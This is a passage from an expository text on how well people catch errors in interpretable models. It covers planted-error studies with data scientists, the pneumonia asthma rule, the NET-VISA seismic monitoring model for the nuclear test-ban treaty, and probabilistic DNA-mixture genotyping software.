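Professionals miss errors in transparent models too. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that used 1994 census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. The researchers had tampered with the data. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age, as a careless analyst might do to fill in missing values, so the model learned that 38-year-olds were unusually likely to have high incomes.

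Six participants used a generalised additive model with a graph for each input. The other five used an opaque model with SHAP, a post hoc method that splits each prediction into contributions from the inputs. Everyone answered six questions, each aimed at a different problem, and the researchers gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion.

| Problem | Participants who noticed, out of 11 |
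|---|---|
| Data from 1994 may not suit present-day predictions | 10 |
| Twenty wrong predictions are too few to show how to improve the model | 8 |
| Missing ages replaced with 38 | 4 |
| Education recorded twice, in two forms | 3 |
| Working hours grouped into arbitrary ranges | 3 |
| One type of job listed under three names | 1 |

The two problems that most people noticed were ones they could have worked out without studying the graphs closely. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems, yet they rated their understanding of the displays at 5.6 out of 7. One user of the transparent model saw the erroneous spike at age 38 on the graph and accepted it, concluding, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

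The study had no group without displays, so we can't tell whether the displays helped or hurt. Eleven people are also too few to compare the two tools.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. They showed about half of them displays with the input names rearranged, so that the least important inputs appeared to matter most. Users of the transparent model read the graphs more accurately and with less mental effort than SHAP users, and they had less confidence in the model when the names were rearranged. But few participants in any group voiced suspicions, and rearranging the names made no significant difference to whether they thought the model was ready for use. About two-thirds of all participants thought it was more or less ready, 14% were neutral and 18% gave it a low rating for readiness. More experienced data scientists were less easily misled.

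One of the researchers, Rich Caruana, is a leading advocate of these additive models, so hostility towards transparent models is unlikely to explain the results.

*Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) included a control group, which the first study lacked. Its 119 machine-learning practitioners worked with the same census data, including the false ages and the duplicated education column. The control group had an opaque model and had to write or adapt code for most of the graphs they wanted. Other groups received ready-made graphs from either an additive model or SHAP. They spent a fifth as much time on the task as the control group, and their answers about the data and the model were 17% less accurate.

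The interactive tools, which the researchers had hoped would make people think harder, took more effort to use and did not improve accuracy. Previous experience with machine learning did not protect people from mistakes either. The participants who answered most accurately tended to be less confident and more sceptical. Doubt may have made them look harder, or good analysts may just doubt more.

This result is more about convenience than transparency. The main figures cover both graphs of a transparent model and post hoc explanations of an opaque one. People in the control group could also investigate their model as much as they liked, and the researchers gave them hints. But they had to decide what to look at, which seems to have made them think about the data. A ready-made graph makes it easier to stop at the first plausible explanation.

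### How researchers found the asthma rule

The strongest evidence that reading a model helps people catch errors comes from the pneumonia research, in which models had learned that asthma lowers a patient's risk of death. Caruana, Lou and colleagues explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that the 1990s project tested both a neural network and a program that learns readable rules, one of which assigned lower risk to pneumonia patients with asthma. The researchers inferred from this rule, not from examining the neural network, that the network must have learned the same thing, since it was trained on the same kind of records.

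The researchers could have repaired the network, for instance by removing asthma from the data and retraining it, but they gave it up because they didn't know what else was wrong with it. If pregnant women had also received intensive treatment and survived more often, for example, the network might have recommended sending them home. The researchers chose logistic regression for use on real patients, although its AUC on one dataset was 0.77, compared with 0.86 for the network. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died as riskier than a randomly chosen survivor.) Logistic regression had also learned the asthma rule, but changing a single weight corrected it.

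Two decades later, Caruana and his colleagues trained an additive model on records of 14,199 pneumonia patients. A doctor could inspect each of its 56 terms as a graph or a heat map. The asthma pattern appeared again. The model also treated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as signs of lower risk, and the researchers suspected that, as with asthma, these patients had received earlier or more aggressive care. The graph for heart rate had a gap between 40 and 120, where most healthy people would be, because someone had entered every normal heart rate as zero.

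On these records, making the model readable reduced its accuracy little, if at all. The additive model's AUC was 0.857, slightly higher than that of two opaque methods, random forests (0.846) and boosted trees (0.849). The old neural network had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same data, which would put it roughly level with the additive model.

The additive model also showed that the earlier inspection was incomplete. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the neural network had probably learned the false lesson about chest pain too, and a similar one about heart disease. Nobody realised this in the 1990s because the rule-learning program, whose readable rules had led researchers to the asthma problem, produced no rules about either.

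The Rashomon effect applies to additive models too. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) compared several ways of training them and found that equally accurate models could contradict each other. Models that relied on only a few inputs could miss patterns in the data and treat rare groups unfairly.

The pneumonia research is a case report, with no comparison group and no planted errors. By 2015, the researchers also knew to look for asthma. The case shows that experts can find dangerous errors by reading a model, but not how often they fail to. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) doesn't settle the question either, because the study was designed to find out whether an editing tool was usable and useful. Seven data scientists looked for surprising patterns in additive models and edited the models.

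### Inspecting a model and checking its predictions

In the apartment experiments, seeing the model's formula did not help participants correct its errors, but it did help the researchers find them. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues knew which apartments the model would misprice because they had read in the formula that it added $350,000 for each bathroom. They remark that such cases would have been harder to find with a black box.

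The researchers asked whether $350,000 per bathroom made sense for every apartment the model might be used to price. Participants had to price one apartment, with the model's answer already on the screen. They could also have asked whether the figure made sense for other apartments, but nothing in the task encouraged them to.

Another advantage of inspecting a model before use is that an error needs to be caught only once. Four of the 11 data scientists noticed the false ages. If five similar people inspected the model independently, the chance that at least one of them would notice is 1 − (7/11)⁵, or about 90%. Only one of the 11 noticed the job listed under three names, so the chance for that error is 38%. Both figures are optimistic, because real colleagues share the same habits and trust the same popular tools, and these data scientists were asked questions that pointed them towards each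 problem. Still, a team inspecting a model can tolerate a fairly low catch rate per person. Someone who checks individual predictions often works alone and has to catch the same error every time it appears.

In the cost formula, inspecting the model lowers its error rate, and only checking individual outputs raises the share of errors caught. A transparent model can have fewer errors because its builders inspect it, even if its users catch no more of the remaining errors. This probably reconciles the results, although no experiment has tested it directly.

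Expertise probably matters too. The pneumonia researchers could recognise the asthma rule as absurd because it contradicts medical knowledge, while the Mechanical Turk workers presumably knew less about Manhattan property. But the workers with a black box knew no more about property and still caught more errors, so a lack of expertise can't explain why workers did worse when they saw the formula.

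The data scientists were experts in models but had no special knowledge of incomes in 1994. Knowing the subject may help more than knowing statistics in spotting an implausible pattern. General experience with machine learning was associated with more scepticism in the 2020 survey but gave no protection in the 2024 experiment. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) observed and interviewed 23 data scientists and found that curiosity drove the novices, while efficiency and caution drove the experts. Caution should help people catch errors, but wanting to finish quickly could cancel the benefit.

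None of these studies ran a proper test, which would give specialists and laypeople the same transparent model with the same planted errors, and have some people inspect the whole model while others check single cases.

### How far the results apply to generative models

All these experiments used predictors, which return a price, a label or a probability. None measured how many errors people caught in the output of a transparent generative model.

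Research on what people want from generative AI is a poor substitute for testing whether they catch its errors, because people can prefer a display that doesn't help them. Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, surveyed 250 users, 94 builders and 56 policymakers. Users mostly wanted to know whether an output was accurate, and they valued sources and indications of the model's confidence. The share of users who ranked a statement of the system's limits among the three most useful features rose from 12% for a low-stakes question to 44% for one about health. In the first apartment experiment, participants reported more confidence in the visible two-fact model's predictions than in the eight-fact black box's, but they used the two equally.

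The results apply best to small generative models of tabular data. A doctor who checks the tables of the diabetes network does much the same thing as the pneumonia researchers. The planted-error studies suggest that some doctors would see the faulty entry and invent a reason for it, so having several people read the tables separately would be sensible. The apartment experiments are less relevant here, because nobody would check 100,000 artificial records one at a time.

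These findings matter more when an expert uses a generative model to judge a single case. Based on the third experiment, it may help to ask experts for their own judgement before they see the model's answer. This should be easy to try, though in the experiment the harm from showing people the formula disappeared and seeing it still gave them no advantage.

The evidence is much weaker for generated text. One paragraph may contain a dozen claims, and an explanation of how a language model chose each word would give readers far more to take in than a formula with eight inputs. But readers can often check a claim against a source without understanding the model, whereas participants in the apartment study could not look up the price. Links to sources might therefore help readers catch errors even if a display of the model's workings distracted them. To test this, researchers would need to plant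 errors in generated text, vary what readers can see, and count both the errors readers catch and the correct statements they reject.

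## Detecting nuclear tests from seismic signals

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty prohibits all nuclear explosions. It opened for signature in 1996 but has not entered into force, because 44 named countries must ratify it first and some have not. A preparatory organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, already runs the monitoring network. According to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the CTBTO had certified 293 of 321 planned stations by the end of 2025. Just over half of the planned stations measure seismic waves. The others monitor sound in the oceans, very low-pitched sound in the air, or radioactive particles and gases.

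The CTBTO's International Data Centre turns these measurements into a bulletin, a list of events with their times, locations and magnitudes. Nearly all the events are earthquakes. Software reports the arrival of a wave whenever the short-term average strength of a station's signal rises far enough above its longer-term average. It measures the arrival's time, amplitude, direction and slowness. Slowness depends on how steeply the wave came up through the Earth, so it indicates how far the wave has travelled. A second program works out which arrivals at different stations came from the same event, and analysts correct the resulting list of events.

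Noise makes the second step hard. In one week of March 2009, the software reported about 120,000 arrivals, while analysts listed 832 events. Arora, Russell and Sudderth report in *NET-VISA* (2013) that the older program for this step, Global Association, missed nearly a third of events in the relevant magnitude range, and that about half of the events it proposed were spurious.

Missing a real event can be much more serious than reporting a false one. An analyst can delete a false event, though this takes time. An analyst can recover a missed event only by noticing the leftover signals and building the event by hand. If nobody does so and the event was a nuclear test, the network has failed at its purpose.

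### How NET-VISA models events and signals

Arora and colleagues began work in 2009 on NET-VISA, a generative model meant to replace Global Association. If X is a list of events and Y is the set of arrivals, Bayes' rule gives

P(X | Y) ∝ P(X) × P(Y | X),

and the program looks for the list X that makes the right-hand side as large as possible.

P(X) is the prior. In the 2013 version, events of magnitude 2 or more happen at random, at an average of 4.6 an hour worldwide. Events become ten times rarer with each unit of magnitude, and all depths down to 700 km are equally likely. The location prior puts 99.9% of the probability on a map built from past earthquakes and spreads the other 0.1% evenly over the globe, so an explosion in a region with no recorded earthquakes remains possible.

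P(Y | X) describes what the network should record if those events occurred. An event sends out several kinds of wave, which seismologists call phases, and the model includes the 14 that account for most detections. A standard table predicts when each phase will reach a station. Because the Earth's crust is uneven, waves can arrive earlier or later than the table predicts, so the model also has a distribution of these differences for each station and phase. It has similar distributions for the waves' direction and slowness.

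A station may also fail to detect a wave. The model calculates the chance of detection from the event's magnitude, depth and distance, with separate weights for each station and phase. If a station has little data, its weights stay close to the average for all stations.

This makes missing signals informative. If a station had a 90% chance of detecting a phase from a proposed event but did not detect it, the event becomes one tenth as probable. If the chance was only 5%, the missing signal hardly matters. Older methods typically locate an event from the arrivals assigned to it and ignore stations that detected nothing.

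The rest of the model accounts for arrivals that no event caused directly. Each station produces false arrivals at its own average rate. The vibrations that follow a strong wave can also set off the detector again, and these repeat arrivals make up as many as half of all arrivals. Arora and colleagues modeled them separately because the program would otherwise infer events that never happened to explain them.

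### Searching for the best list of events

No computer could compare every possible list of events, so NET-VISA starts with one list and improves it in small steps. It first treats all arrivals as false or as repeats. For each arrival, it then assumes that the signal is a P wave (the fastest kind) from an event at the surface, and uses the wave's direction and slowness to estimate a rough location. It tries points around that location and keeps the event that best explains the available arrivals, provided that the event is more likely to have happened than not. It repeats this until it finds no more such events.

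Next, the program alternates between two steps. It reassigns each arrival to the event and phase that best explain it, then tries 100 random changes to each event's location, depth, time and magnitude and picks the best. After alternating between these steps, it deletes any event that has become less probable than its absence. It then moves the half-hour window forward 15 minutes and starts again.

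This method can miss the best list if no series of small improvements leads to it. It also involves far too much computation for a person to repeat. Processing one week of data took about four and a half days on a single core.

### Tracing an event to its signals

An analyst doesn't need to repeat the search to check an event it proposes. Arora and colleagues give each event a score, which compares the probability that it happened with the probability that it didn't and its signals were noise. Taking logarithms turns the score into a sum:

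score = log(prior) + Σ log(1 − p) + Σ [log(p / (1 − p)) + log(f / g)].

Here p is the chance that a station detects a given phase, f is the probability of an arrival's measurements if the event caused it, and g is their probability otherwise. The first sum covers every combination of station and phase. The second covers only the arrivals assigned to the event, so each supporting signal has its own term in the total. A positive total favours the event.

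Arora and colleagues published these numbers for a small event on 22 March 2009, under the sea north of New Zealand. The table shows the model's scores for three versions of the event. The "everything else" row is the total minus the other rows, and includes the penalties for stations that detected nothing.

| Part of the score | NET-VISA | Analysts | Global Association |
|---|---|---|---|
| P wave at station ASAR | 12.6 | 13.1 | 13.0 |
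| P wave at station WRA | 14.8 | 15.0 | 15.1 |
| Third signal | 8.8 | 7.8 | 1.2 |
| Prior for location | −9.9 | −10.9 | −17.2 |
| Everything else | −10.3 | −11.7 | −13.9 |
| Total | 16.0 | 13.3 | −1.8 |

The first two signals are the same in every version, but Global Association's third, from a station called PLCA, barely fits the event. NET-VISA and the analysts instead used a wave called Sn at Urewera, in New Zealand. Global Association's rules allow an Sn wave only if the program has also assigned the event a faster wave, Pn, at the same station. The detection software had missed the Pn wave, and the analysts added it by hand.

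According to the published coordinates, Global Association put the event about 680 km from the analysts' location, and NET-VISA put it about 250 km away. NET-VISA's location calls for caution, since the table shows that part of its advantage over the analysts' location comes from the prior, which favors areas with more past earthquakes.

These numbers are a faithful explanation, since the program uses the same terms to decide whether to keep an event. But they are more useful for rejecting false events than for finding missed ones, because an event the search never proposed has no score. An analyst who suspects such an event can still use the model to score it. None of the evaluations of NET-VISA measured whether seeing the scores helps analysts catch more errors.

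### How many events it finds

The claim that NET-VISA misses about 60% fewer events comes from a test on the week of data from March 2009. Arora and colleagues trained the model on two and a half months of other data and compared both programs' results with the analysts' list. Later tests used the official bulletin instead, which leaves out events that too few primary stations recorded.

| Test period | Found by Global Association | Found by NET-VISA | Reduction in missed events |
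|---|---|---|---|
| One week, March 2009 | 69.7% | 88.5% | 62% |
| Three months from June 2012 | 75.0% | 86.3% | 45% |
| 27.5 hours after the Tohoku earthquake, March 2011 | 69.3% | 80.0% | 35% |
| July 2018 to July 2019 | 69.8% | 86.4% | 55% |

The data centre carried out the second and third tests itself. In the three-month test, 340 of the 7,898 events had fewer than two usable automatic arrivals, so neither program could have matched them. Without those events, the reduction is also about 55%. NET-VISA consistently does much better than the older program, but a 60% reduction is near the top of the range.

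In the three-month test, about half of NET-VISA's events matched the bulletin, compared with 48% for Global Association, so NET-VISA wasn't proposing events indiscriminately. Some of its unmatched events may also have been real. In the continental United States, a denser national network recorded 13 earthquakes with local magnitudes between 3.0 and 4.5 during the week in 2009. NET-VISA found seven of them, while the analysts' list contained one.

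The analysts' lists are also an imperfect standard because the analysts reviewed output from the programs being compared. Until 2018 they started from Global Association's events, which probably favoured that program in the comparison. From 2018 they also reviewed NET-VISA's events, which could favour NET-VISA in the last row.

NET-VISA's advantage was largest when the evidence was limited. When the stations that detected an event were all in roughly the same direction from it, NET-VISA found 77% of events and Global Association found 49%. Both programs found all the events that were surrounded by detecting stations. Of the 31 events more than 400 km deep, NET-VISA found 17 and Global Association found 20, but 31 events are too few to establish that NET-VISA is worse at that depth. Such a weakness would matter less for the treaty than for seismology, because nuclear tests happen near the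 surface.

### Rare explosions and the prior

These figures are mostly about earthquakes. The only nuclear tests known since 1998 are North Korea's six, from 2006 to 2017, and the older program, Global Association, detected all of them. So NET-VISA's record cannot show that it would catch a test that Global Association missed. The argument that it would is based on its better results for weakly recorded events in general.

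During the evaluation, people asked whether a prior built from past earthquakes might make the model miss an explosion in a place with no history of earthquakes. The result for North Korea's 2013 test was reassuring. In a trial run on that year's data, the test's total score was 821.5, after the location prior had subtracted only 12.7.

That was a strong, well-recorded explosion, and a small one would have less evidence to spare. If the New Zealand event's three signals had come from somewhere as quiet as Global Association's proposed location, the total would have fallen from 16.0 to 8.7, which still clearly favours a real event. However, an event that scored 5 in an earthquake zone could fall below zero in a quiet region. Because the model's assumption is written down as a number, anyone who considers that risk too great can calculate the effect of raising the 0.1% that the model spreads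 evenly over the globe.

### Ten-year priors and the cost of a missed event

NET-VISA originally relearned most of its seismic distributions every week from about two months of recent data. Experts worried that a failure during training could disrupt daily operations. *Software Engineering Aspects of Modifying and Enhancing NET-VISA* (Shashkin, Khukhuudei and colleagues, 2025) describes an alternative called "long-term priors", which are distributions learned from about ten years of data.

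They compared the two versions on events from 13 May to 8 July, using the analysts' full list as the reference. Overlap, the share of the analysts' events that NET-VISA also found, rose from 0.770 to 0.780. Mismatch, which combines missed and false events, fell from 0.233 to 0.228. These gains are small, and stability is the stronger argument for the change. About 22% of the analysts' events still had no match, which is worse than in the 2009 test, but the two tests used different periods and may have used different matching rules.

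The mismatch measure gives a missed event roughly ten times the weight of a false one. Shashkin and colleagues chose this weighting because missing real events can have far worse operational consequences than including a few uncertain ones. The weighting quantifies this difference, which the general cost formula left out.

It also gives a rule for how many doubtful events to show analysts. If missing a real event is ten times as bad as showing a false one, an extra event is worth showing when its chance of being real is above one in eleven, or about 9%. In a trial before NET-VISA entered daily use, analysts reviewed 116 events that were missing from their own finished list for three days of data. They judged 42 of them, or 36%, to be real, which is well above the 9% needed to justify the extra work.

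But the weight of ten is for an average event, which is an earthquake. Missing a nuclear test would be far worse than ten false alarms. Since the measure counts all missed events equally, a new version could also reduce its mismatch by finding more minor earthquakes without getting better at detecting explosions.

### Sixteen years from proposal to approval

The data centre began producing a second automatic bulletin with NET-VISA in July 2017, and all its analysts have used it since January 2018. They still started from Global Association's list, and after reviewing it they could press a button to see the additional events NET-VISA had found.

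*Advances and Status of Generative Modeling for Network Processing at the CTBTO* (Arora, 2019) claims that this added 10% more events to the official bulletin. A cruder measure shows a smaller increase: over the 1,200 days from mid-January 2018, the analysts' full list had 4.6% more events than in an earlier period of the same length, or about seven more a day. The two figures refer to different lists, and changes in the network or in the number of earthquakes could have affected the 4.6% figure.

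This arrangement used only some of what NET-VISA could do, because analysts still had to correct the older program's mistakes first. *Evaluating the Contribution of Scanning Processes* (Ali and Alamneh, 2025) found that about 17% of the events in the final bulletin came from searches for events missing from Global Association's list. Most of these were below magnitude 4. The NET-VISA button is one of the tools for these searches, so the 17% counts events missed by the older program, not by NET-VISA. Ali and Alamneh recommended making NET-VISA part of the automatic process.

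The CTBTO was cautious for years about replacing Global Association with NET-VISA. Le Bras (2019) wrote in *machine-learning tool NET-VISA from cradle to adulthood* that the replacement would happen "if sufficient confidence is established". Miljanovic Tamarit, Arora and colleagues (2023) reported in *Status of NET-VISA Toward the Operational use for Nuclear Explosion Monitoring* that in June 2023 they were still testing NET-VISA in a configuration that reproduced the full working system.

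The delay had several causes. The automatic lists would give the first sign of a suspicious explosion, so a fault in the program could affect every later step. The developers had to extend the model from rock to water and air, and to answer the concerns about weekly training and quiet regions. Large earthquakes also required much more computing power. NET-VISA needed a machine with 160 processor cores to keep up with the aftershocks of the Tohoku earthquake, whereas six cores were enough in normal periods.

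The program also needed approval from Working Group B, a technical body that brings together the treaty's 187 signatory states, according to the Norwegian research institute NORSAR. The process wasn't quick, even though a model whose assumptions every state can inspect might seem easier to approve.

In 2025, Working Group B accepted NET-VISA with long-term priors as the starting point for analysts' review, in place of Global Association. CTBTO reported this decision in its annual report, published in June 2026, but did not say that the switch had taken place.

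### Whether explainability was the reason

Arora and colleagues chose a probabilistic model because travel times are uncertain, most detections are false, and the program has to combine many kinds of weak evidence. The benefits they emphasised were fewer missed events and less work for analysts. They did not justify the design by its explainability, though they valued having seismological knowledge in explicit form, mainly because other experts could then improve parts of the model and contribute them as modules.

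A separate project came closest to aiming for explainability. *Model Visualization for NET-VISA* (Kuzma, 2013) described a tool under development for "peeking into" the model. The tool would let people examine each station's detection rates and the assumptions behind NET-VISA's decisions, and check after each retraining that the training had worked and the network had not changed unexpectedly.

Explicit assumptions also made the model's faults easier to list. Arora and colleagues pointed out that it treats events as independent, which is false for aftershocks. Near the Tohoku earthquake, aftershocks came at five times the usual rate of events for the whole Earth. The model also ignores a wave's direction when estimating the chance that a station detects it, although local geology may make waves from some directions harder to detect.

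NET-VISA is also limited to the arrivals that the detection software reports. A proposed successor, SIGVISA, would model the recorded signals themselves, so weak signals that never crossed a station's threshold could count as evidence. Seismologists could still understand its hidden variables, which *Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* describes as "interpretable" physical quantities, such as the arrival times and amplitudes of waves.

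NET-VISA shows no loss of performance compared with the program it is meant to replace. How it compares with the best opaque alternative is unknown, because none of these papers, posters and reports tests it against a deep-learning system on the same data. The closest comparison is in the 2013 paper, which includes results for Global Association's events after a support vector machine, an older machine-learning method, had ranked them by how likely they were to be real. At the strictest settings, NET-VISA appeared to make more confident mistakes than this combination, but many of the supposed mistakes turned out to be real events that the analysts had missed. NET-VISA's advantage over a set of hand-written rules from the 1990s doesn't show whether it would outperform a neural network trained on the same arrivals.

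## Interpreting DNA mixtures for criminal trials

Forensic laboratories, like the nuclear monitors, must work out which hidden sources produced a set of noisy signals. Here the sources are the people whose DNA is on a weapon or a piece of clothing. An uncaught error can help convict an innocent person or clear a guilty one.

Forensic scientists call their method for interpreting DNA mixtures probabilistic genotyping. The Federal Judicial Center's *Probabilistic Genotyping Systems for Low-Quality and Mixture Forensic Samples* names TrueAllele and STRmix as the programs most used in the United States. Both are commercial. EuroForMix, developed in Europe, is open source, so anyone can read its code.

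A laboratory looks at sites in the DNA, called loci, where a short sequence repeats. The number of repeats varies between people, and each version is called an allele. At each site, a person inherits one allele from each parent. The laboratory copies these stretches of DNA many times and plots the result as a row of peaks. A peak's position gives the number of repeats, and its height depends on how much of that allele was in the sample.

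### The likelihood ratio for one person's DNA

Suppose a bloodstain came from one person and has clear peaks at 12 and 14 repeats. In the population, 10% of the alleles at this site have 12 repeats and 20% have 14. A person can inherit the 12 from either parent, so the share of people with this pair is 2 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.04.

The suspect has the same pair. The probability of seeing these two peaks is 1 if he left the blood and the measurement is free of error, and 0.04 if an unrelated stranger left it. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1 / 0.04 = 25, so the evidence is 25 times as probable if the suspect left the blood as it is if a stranger did.

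If the laboratory examines ten independent sites with these frequencies and the suspect matches at all of them, the ratios multiply to 25¹⁰, or about 95 trillion.

This ratio is not the probability that the suspect left the blood. To get the odds that he did, someone has to multiply it by odds based on the other evidence. If those were a million to one against him, a ratio of 25 would still leave them at 40,000 to one against, while a ratio of 95 trillion would make them 95 million to one in favour. According to *A Review of Probabilistic Genotyping Systems* (Gill, Benschop and colleagues, 2021), raising a ratio beyond a billion makes no difference to a jury, and the United Kingdom caps reported ratios at that level. Developers of both STRmix and EuroForMix co-wrote the review.

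A ratio that compares a suspect only with an unrelated stranger can also mislead a court when a relative is a plausible source. Gill and colleagues describe a test on a three-person mixture in which researchers replaced a true contributor with 100 simulated siblings. Most siblings got ratios below 1, but six got more than 100 and two got about a million. When the researchers instead compared each of those two siblings with the true contributor, the ratios fell below 1. The original ratios were not mistakes, because a sibling is a much better match than a stranger.

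### What mixtures, missing peaks and artefacts add

Now suppose two people touched a knife, and one site has four peaks:

| Repeats | 12 | 14 | 16 | 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak height | 1,000 | 950 | 210 | 190 |

The suspect again has 12 and 14. If we ignore the heights, two unknown people could split these four alleles in six ways, so the ratio falls from 25 to 25 / 6, or about 4.2. Over ten such sites, the ratio would be 1.6 million instead of 95 trillion.

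The peak heights restore most of the evidence's lost strength. Four of the six ways to divide the peaks between the two people give each person one tall peak and one short one, which is very unlikely. The other two differ only in who left more DNA. If the question is whether the suspect or a stranger was the main contributor, the ratio returns to nearly 25.

Programs make this calculation for every combination of genotypes that might explain the peaks. (A genotype is a person's pair of alleles at a site.) If S_j is one such combination and w_j is the probability of the measured peaks given that combination, then

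LR = Σ w_j Pr(S_j | H₁) / Σ w_j Pr(S_j | H₂).

H₁ is typically the hypothesis that the suspect and some unknown people contributed, and H₂ that only unknown people did. The probabilities of the combinations come from population genetics. The programs differ mostly in how they calculate the weights, w_j.

The oldest methods set every weight to 0 or 1, because they treated a combination as either possible or impossible. Later programs, such as LRmix and Lab Retriever, allow for missing or accidental peaks but make little or no direct use of peak heights. STRmix, TrueAllele and EuroForMix model the heights too.

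Missing peaks are common when there is very little DNA, because one of a person's alleles may fail to show up. Forensic scientists call this drop-out. Suppose a faint stain came from one person and shows only the 12 peak, although the suspect has 12 and 14. The oldest methods would exclude him. If each allele has a probability D of dropping out, and no stray peaks appear, the ratio is

D(1 − D) / [0.1²(1 − D²) + 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 × D(1 − D)].

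The first term in the denominator covers strangers with two copies of the 12 allele, and the second covers strangers with one copy whose other allele also dropped out. The ratio is about 4.5 if D is 0.3, which supports the suspect's presence, but 0.84 if D is 0.01, which counts slightly against it. The peaks are the same in both cases, so whether they support the suspect's presence depends on an assumption about the laboratory's process.

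Copying also creates false peaks. The most common, called stutter, is a small peak one repeat below a real one. A tall peak at 14 repeats could produce a small one at 13 that looks like the allele of someone who left only a trace of DNA. Stray fragments from contamination can add other peaks (drop-in), and damage to old DNA shrinks the peaks of longer alleles more than those of shorter ones. A good model includes a separate probability for each of these effects.

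Finally, nobody knows how many people contributed to a real sample. The Federal Judicial Center warns that, because people share alleles, a four-person mixture can look as if it came from two or three. Analysts usually enter the number themselves. Entering too low a number tends to exclude the person who left the least DNA, while entering too high a number tends to produce weak support for the claim that people who left none were contributors.

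### What outsiders can see of three programs

STRmix grew out of a failure of the older methods. In 2009, police scientists in Victoria, Australia, realised that their program assumed no alleles ever dropped out, and that they had been using it on samples where some had. When they redid the calculations, one ratio fell from 550 billion to 3. The state's police chief banned all DNA evidence from court until the problem was fixed. Laboratories across Australia and New Zealand then formed a group to agree on better methods, and two of its members, John Buckleton and Duncan Taylor, began the work that became STRmix. They and a third developer, Jo-Anne Bright, had it in use by August 2012.

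STRmix's developers expected lawyers to challenge the program. In an interview for ISHI News' *Building STRmix™ from the Ground Up*, Bright said the team was "really transparent about the models that went into it" because they knew laboratories in many countries would rely on it in court. Explainability was one reason they published the model, but they chose a probabilistic one mainly because the older approach couldn't handle missing peaks.

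STRmix treats a peak's measured height O as random around an expected height E:

ln O ~ Normal(ln E, c² / (E + b/E)).

The laboratory estimates c² from samples it made from known people. When b is about 1,000, its usual value, the variance for an expected height of 100 is nine times the variance for an expected height of 1,000. A poor fit to a faint peak therefore counts much less against a combination of genotypes than an equally poor fit to a strong peak.

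To find the weights, the program starts with random genotypes and random values for quantities such as the amount of DNA from each person. It then proposes small random changes, accepting or rejecting each according to how well the result explains the peaks. A combination's weight is the share of time the program spends on it. Because the changes are random, two runs on the same data give slightly different ratios. EuroForMix uses a different curve for peak heights, a gamma distribution. It also uses the values of the unknown quantities that make the evidence most probable under each hypothesis, rather than averaging over many values.

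The three programs differ most in who may read their code.

| | STRmix | TrueAllele | EuroForMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equations | Published in many papers and collected in a manual that defence teams can read under a confidentiality agreement | Defence lawyers in the *Anderson* case received the algorithm | Published, with worked exercises online |
| Validation | More than 3,000 laboratory-made profiles; the developers took part in most published studies | 42 studies, eight of them peer-reviewed; the founder co-wrote seven of those eight | Published studies by the developers and others, with some data online |
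| Source code | Open to defence experts under a confidentiality agreement | Confidential access subject to the company's policies | Open to everyone |

Cybergenetics, the Pittsburgh company that makes TrueAllele, describes its access policy in *TrueAllele Reliability Upheld in Over 50 Admissibility Challenges*. The company offers legal teams a working copy of the program to run on their own case.

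People can test all three programs without reading the code, because a correct model limits how often non-contributors get high likelihood ratios. Any result with a ratio of at least x is at least x times as probable if the suspect contributed as it is if he didn't. The probabilities of all such results add up to at most 1 if he contributed, so they add up to at most 1/x if he didn't. If the model is right, at most one non-contributor in a thousand should get a ratio of 1,000 or more.

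STRmix's testers have compared profiles with non-contributors hundreds of millions of times, which is enough to check a likelihood ratio of a million but far too few to check a trillion. Statisticians can check higher ratios by deliberately generating the rare profiles that produce them, a technique called importance sampling, but this relies more heavily on the model itself. A high ratio from a database search is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because up to one in 1,000 non-contributors could have a ratio above 1,000. Among a million unrelated people, that could be up to 1,000 innocent people.

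### When two readable models disagree

In one American federal case, experts ran both commercial programs on the same sample, which contained little DNA. STRmix calculated that the evidence was 24 times more probable if the suspect had not contributed. TrueAllele calculated that it was between 1.2 million and 16.7 million times more probable if he had, depending on the reference population.

Thompson (2023), in *Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA*, traced the disagreement site by site to differences in how tall a peak had to be to count, how the programs divided the DNA between contributors, and other modelling choices. TrueAllele also used an improvised procedure to assign ratios at some sites. None of these choices is obviously absurd, and Thompson concluded that such analyses rest on "a lattice of contestable assumptions".

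Transparency helped Thompson find these causes, because each ratio is a product of contributions from separate sites. But finding them did not settle the disagreement, because neither program's equations can show whose DNA was on the item. Thompson proposes testing the programs on known samples that closely resemble the evidence.

A similar disagreement arose in New York's prosecution of Oral Nicholas Hillary for the murder of a 12-year-old boy. STRmix gave a likelihood ratio of about 100,000. Gill and colleagues write that TrueAllele's ratio is unknown but was plausibly just under 1. In August 2016, the judge excluded the STRmix evidence, as TrueAllele's maker, Cybergenetics, announced in *STRmix precluded as inadmissible DNA evidence in Hillary case* (2016).

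Some researchers would call the evidence inconclusive whenever two programs give likelihood ratios on opposite sides of 1. Gill and colleagues think this is reasonable but would rather find the cause of the disagreement and fix it. They also point out that 1 isn't a special threshold for a decision. A court that starts with odds of a million to one against the suspect being a contributor to the DNA should care most about whether the ratio is above or below a million.

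People cause much of the variation between results. When many laboratories used STRmix, with the same equations, to analyse the same two samples, the 176 likelihood ratios for one sample ranged only from about 10²⁸ to 10²⁹. For the other, nine of 173 analyses wrongly excluded a true contributor because the analyst had entered one person too few. The remaining likelihood ratios ranged from about 20,000 to 4 million, mostly because of settings in the software that reads the peaks.

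### When the software does something else

People can learn from a published model what a program is supposed to calculate, but they also need to know whether the program does so. New York City's Forensic Statistical Tool (FST) shows that it may not. The city's DNA laboratory developed FST and used it in many criminal cases. Nathan Adams, a software engineer, reviewed its code for the defence in *United States v. Johnson*. Public defenders Sellitti and Lerer (2025) recount in *Proposed Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* that he found an undisclosed change that made the program behave differently from the version in its original validation study.

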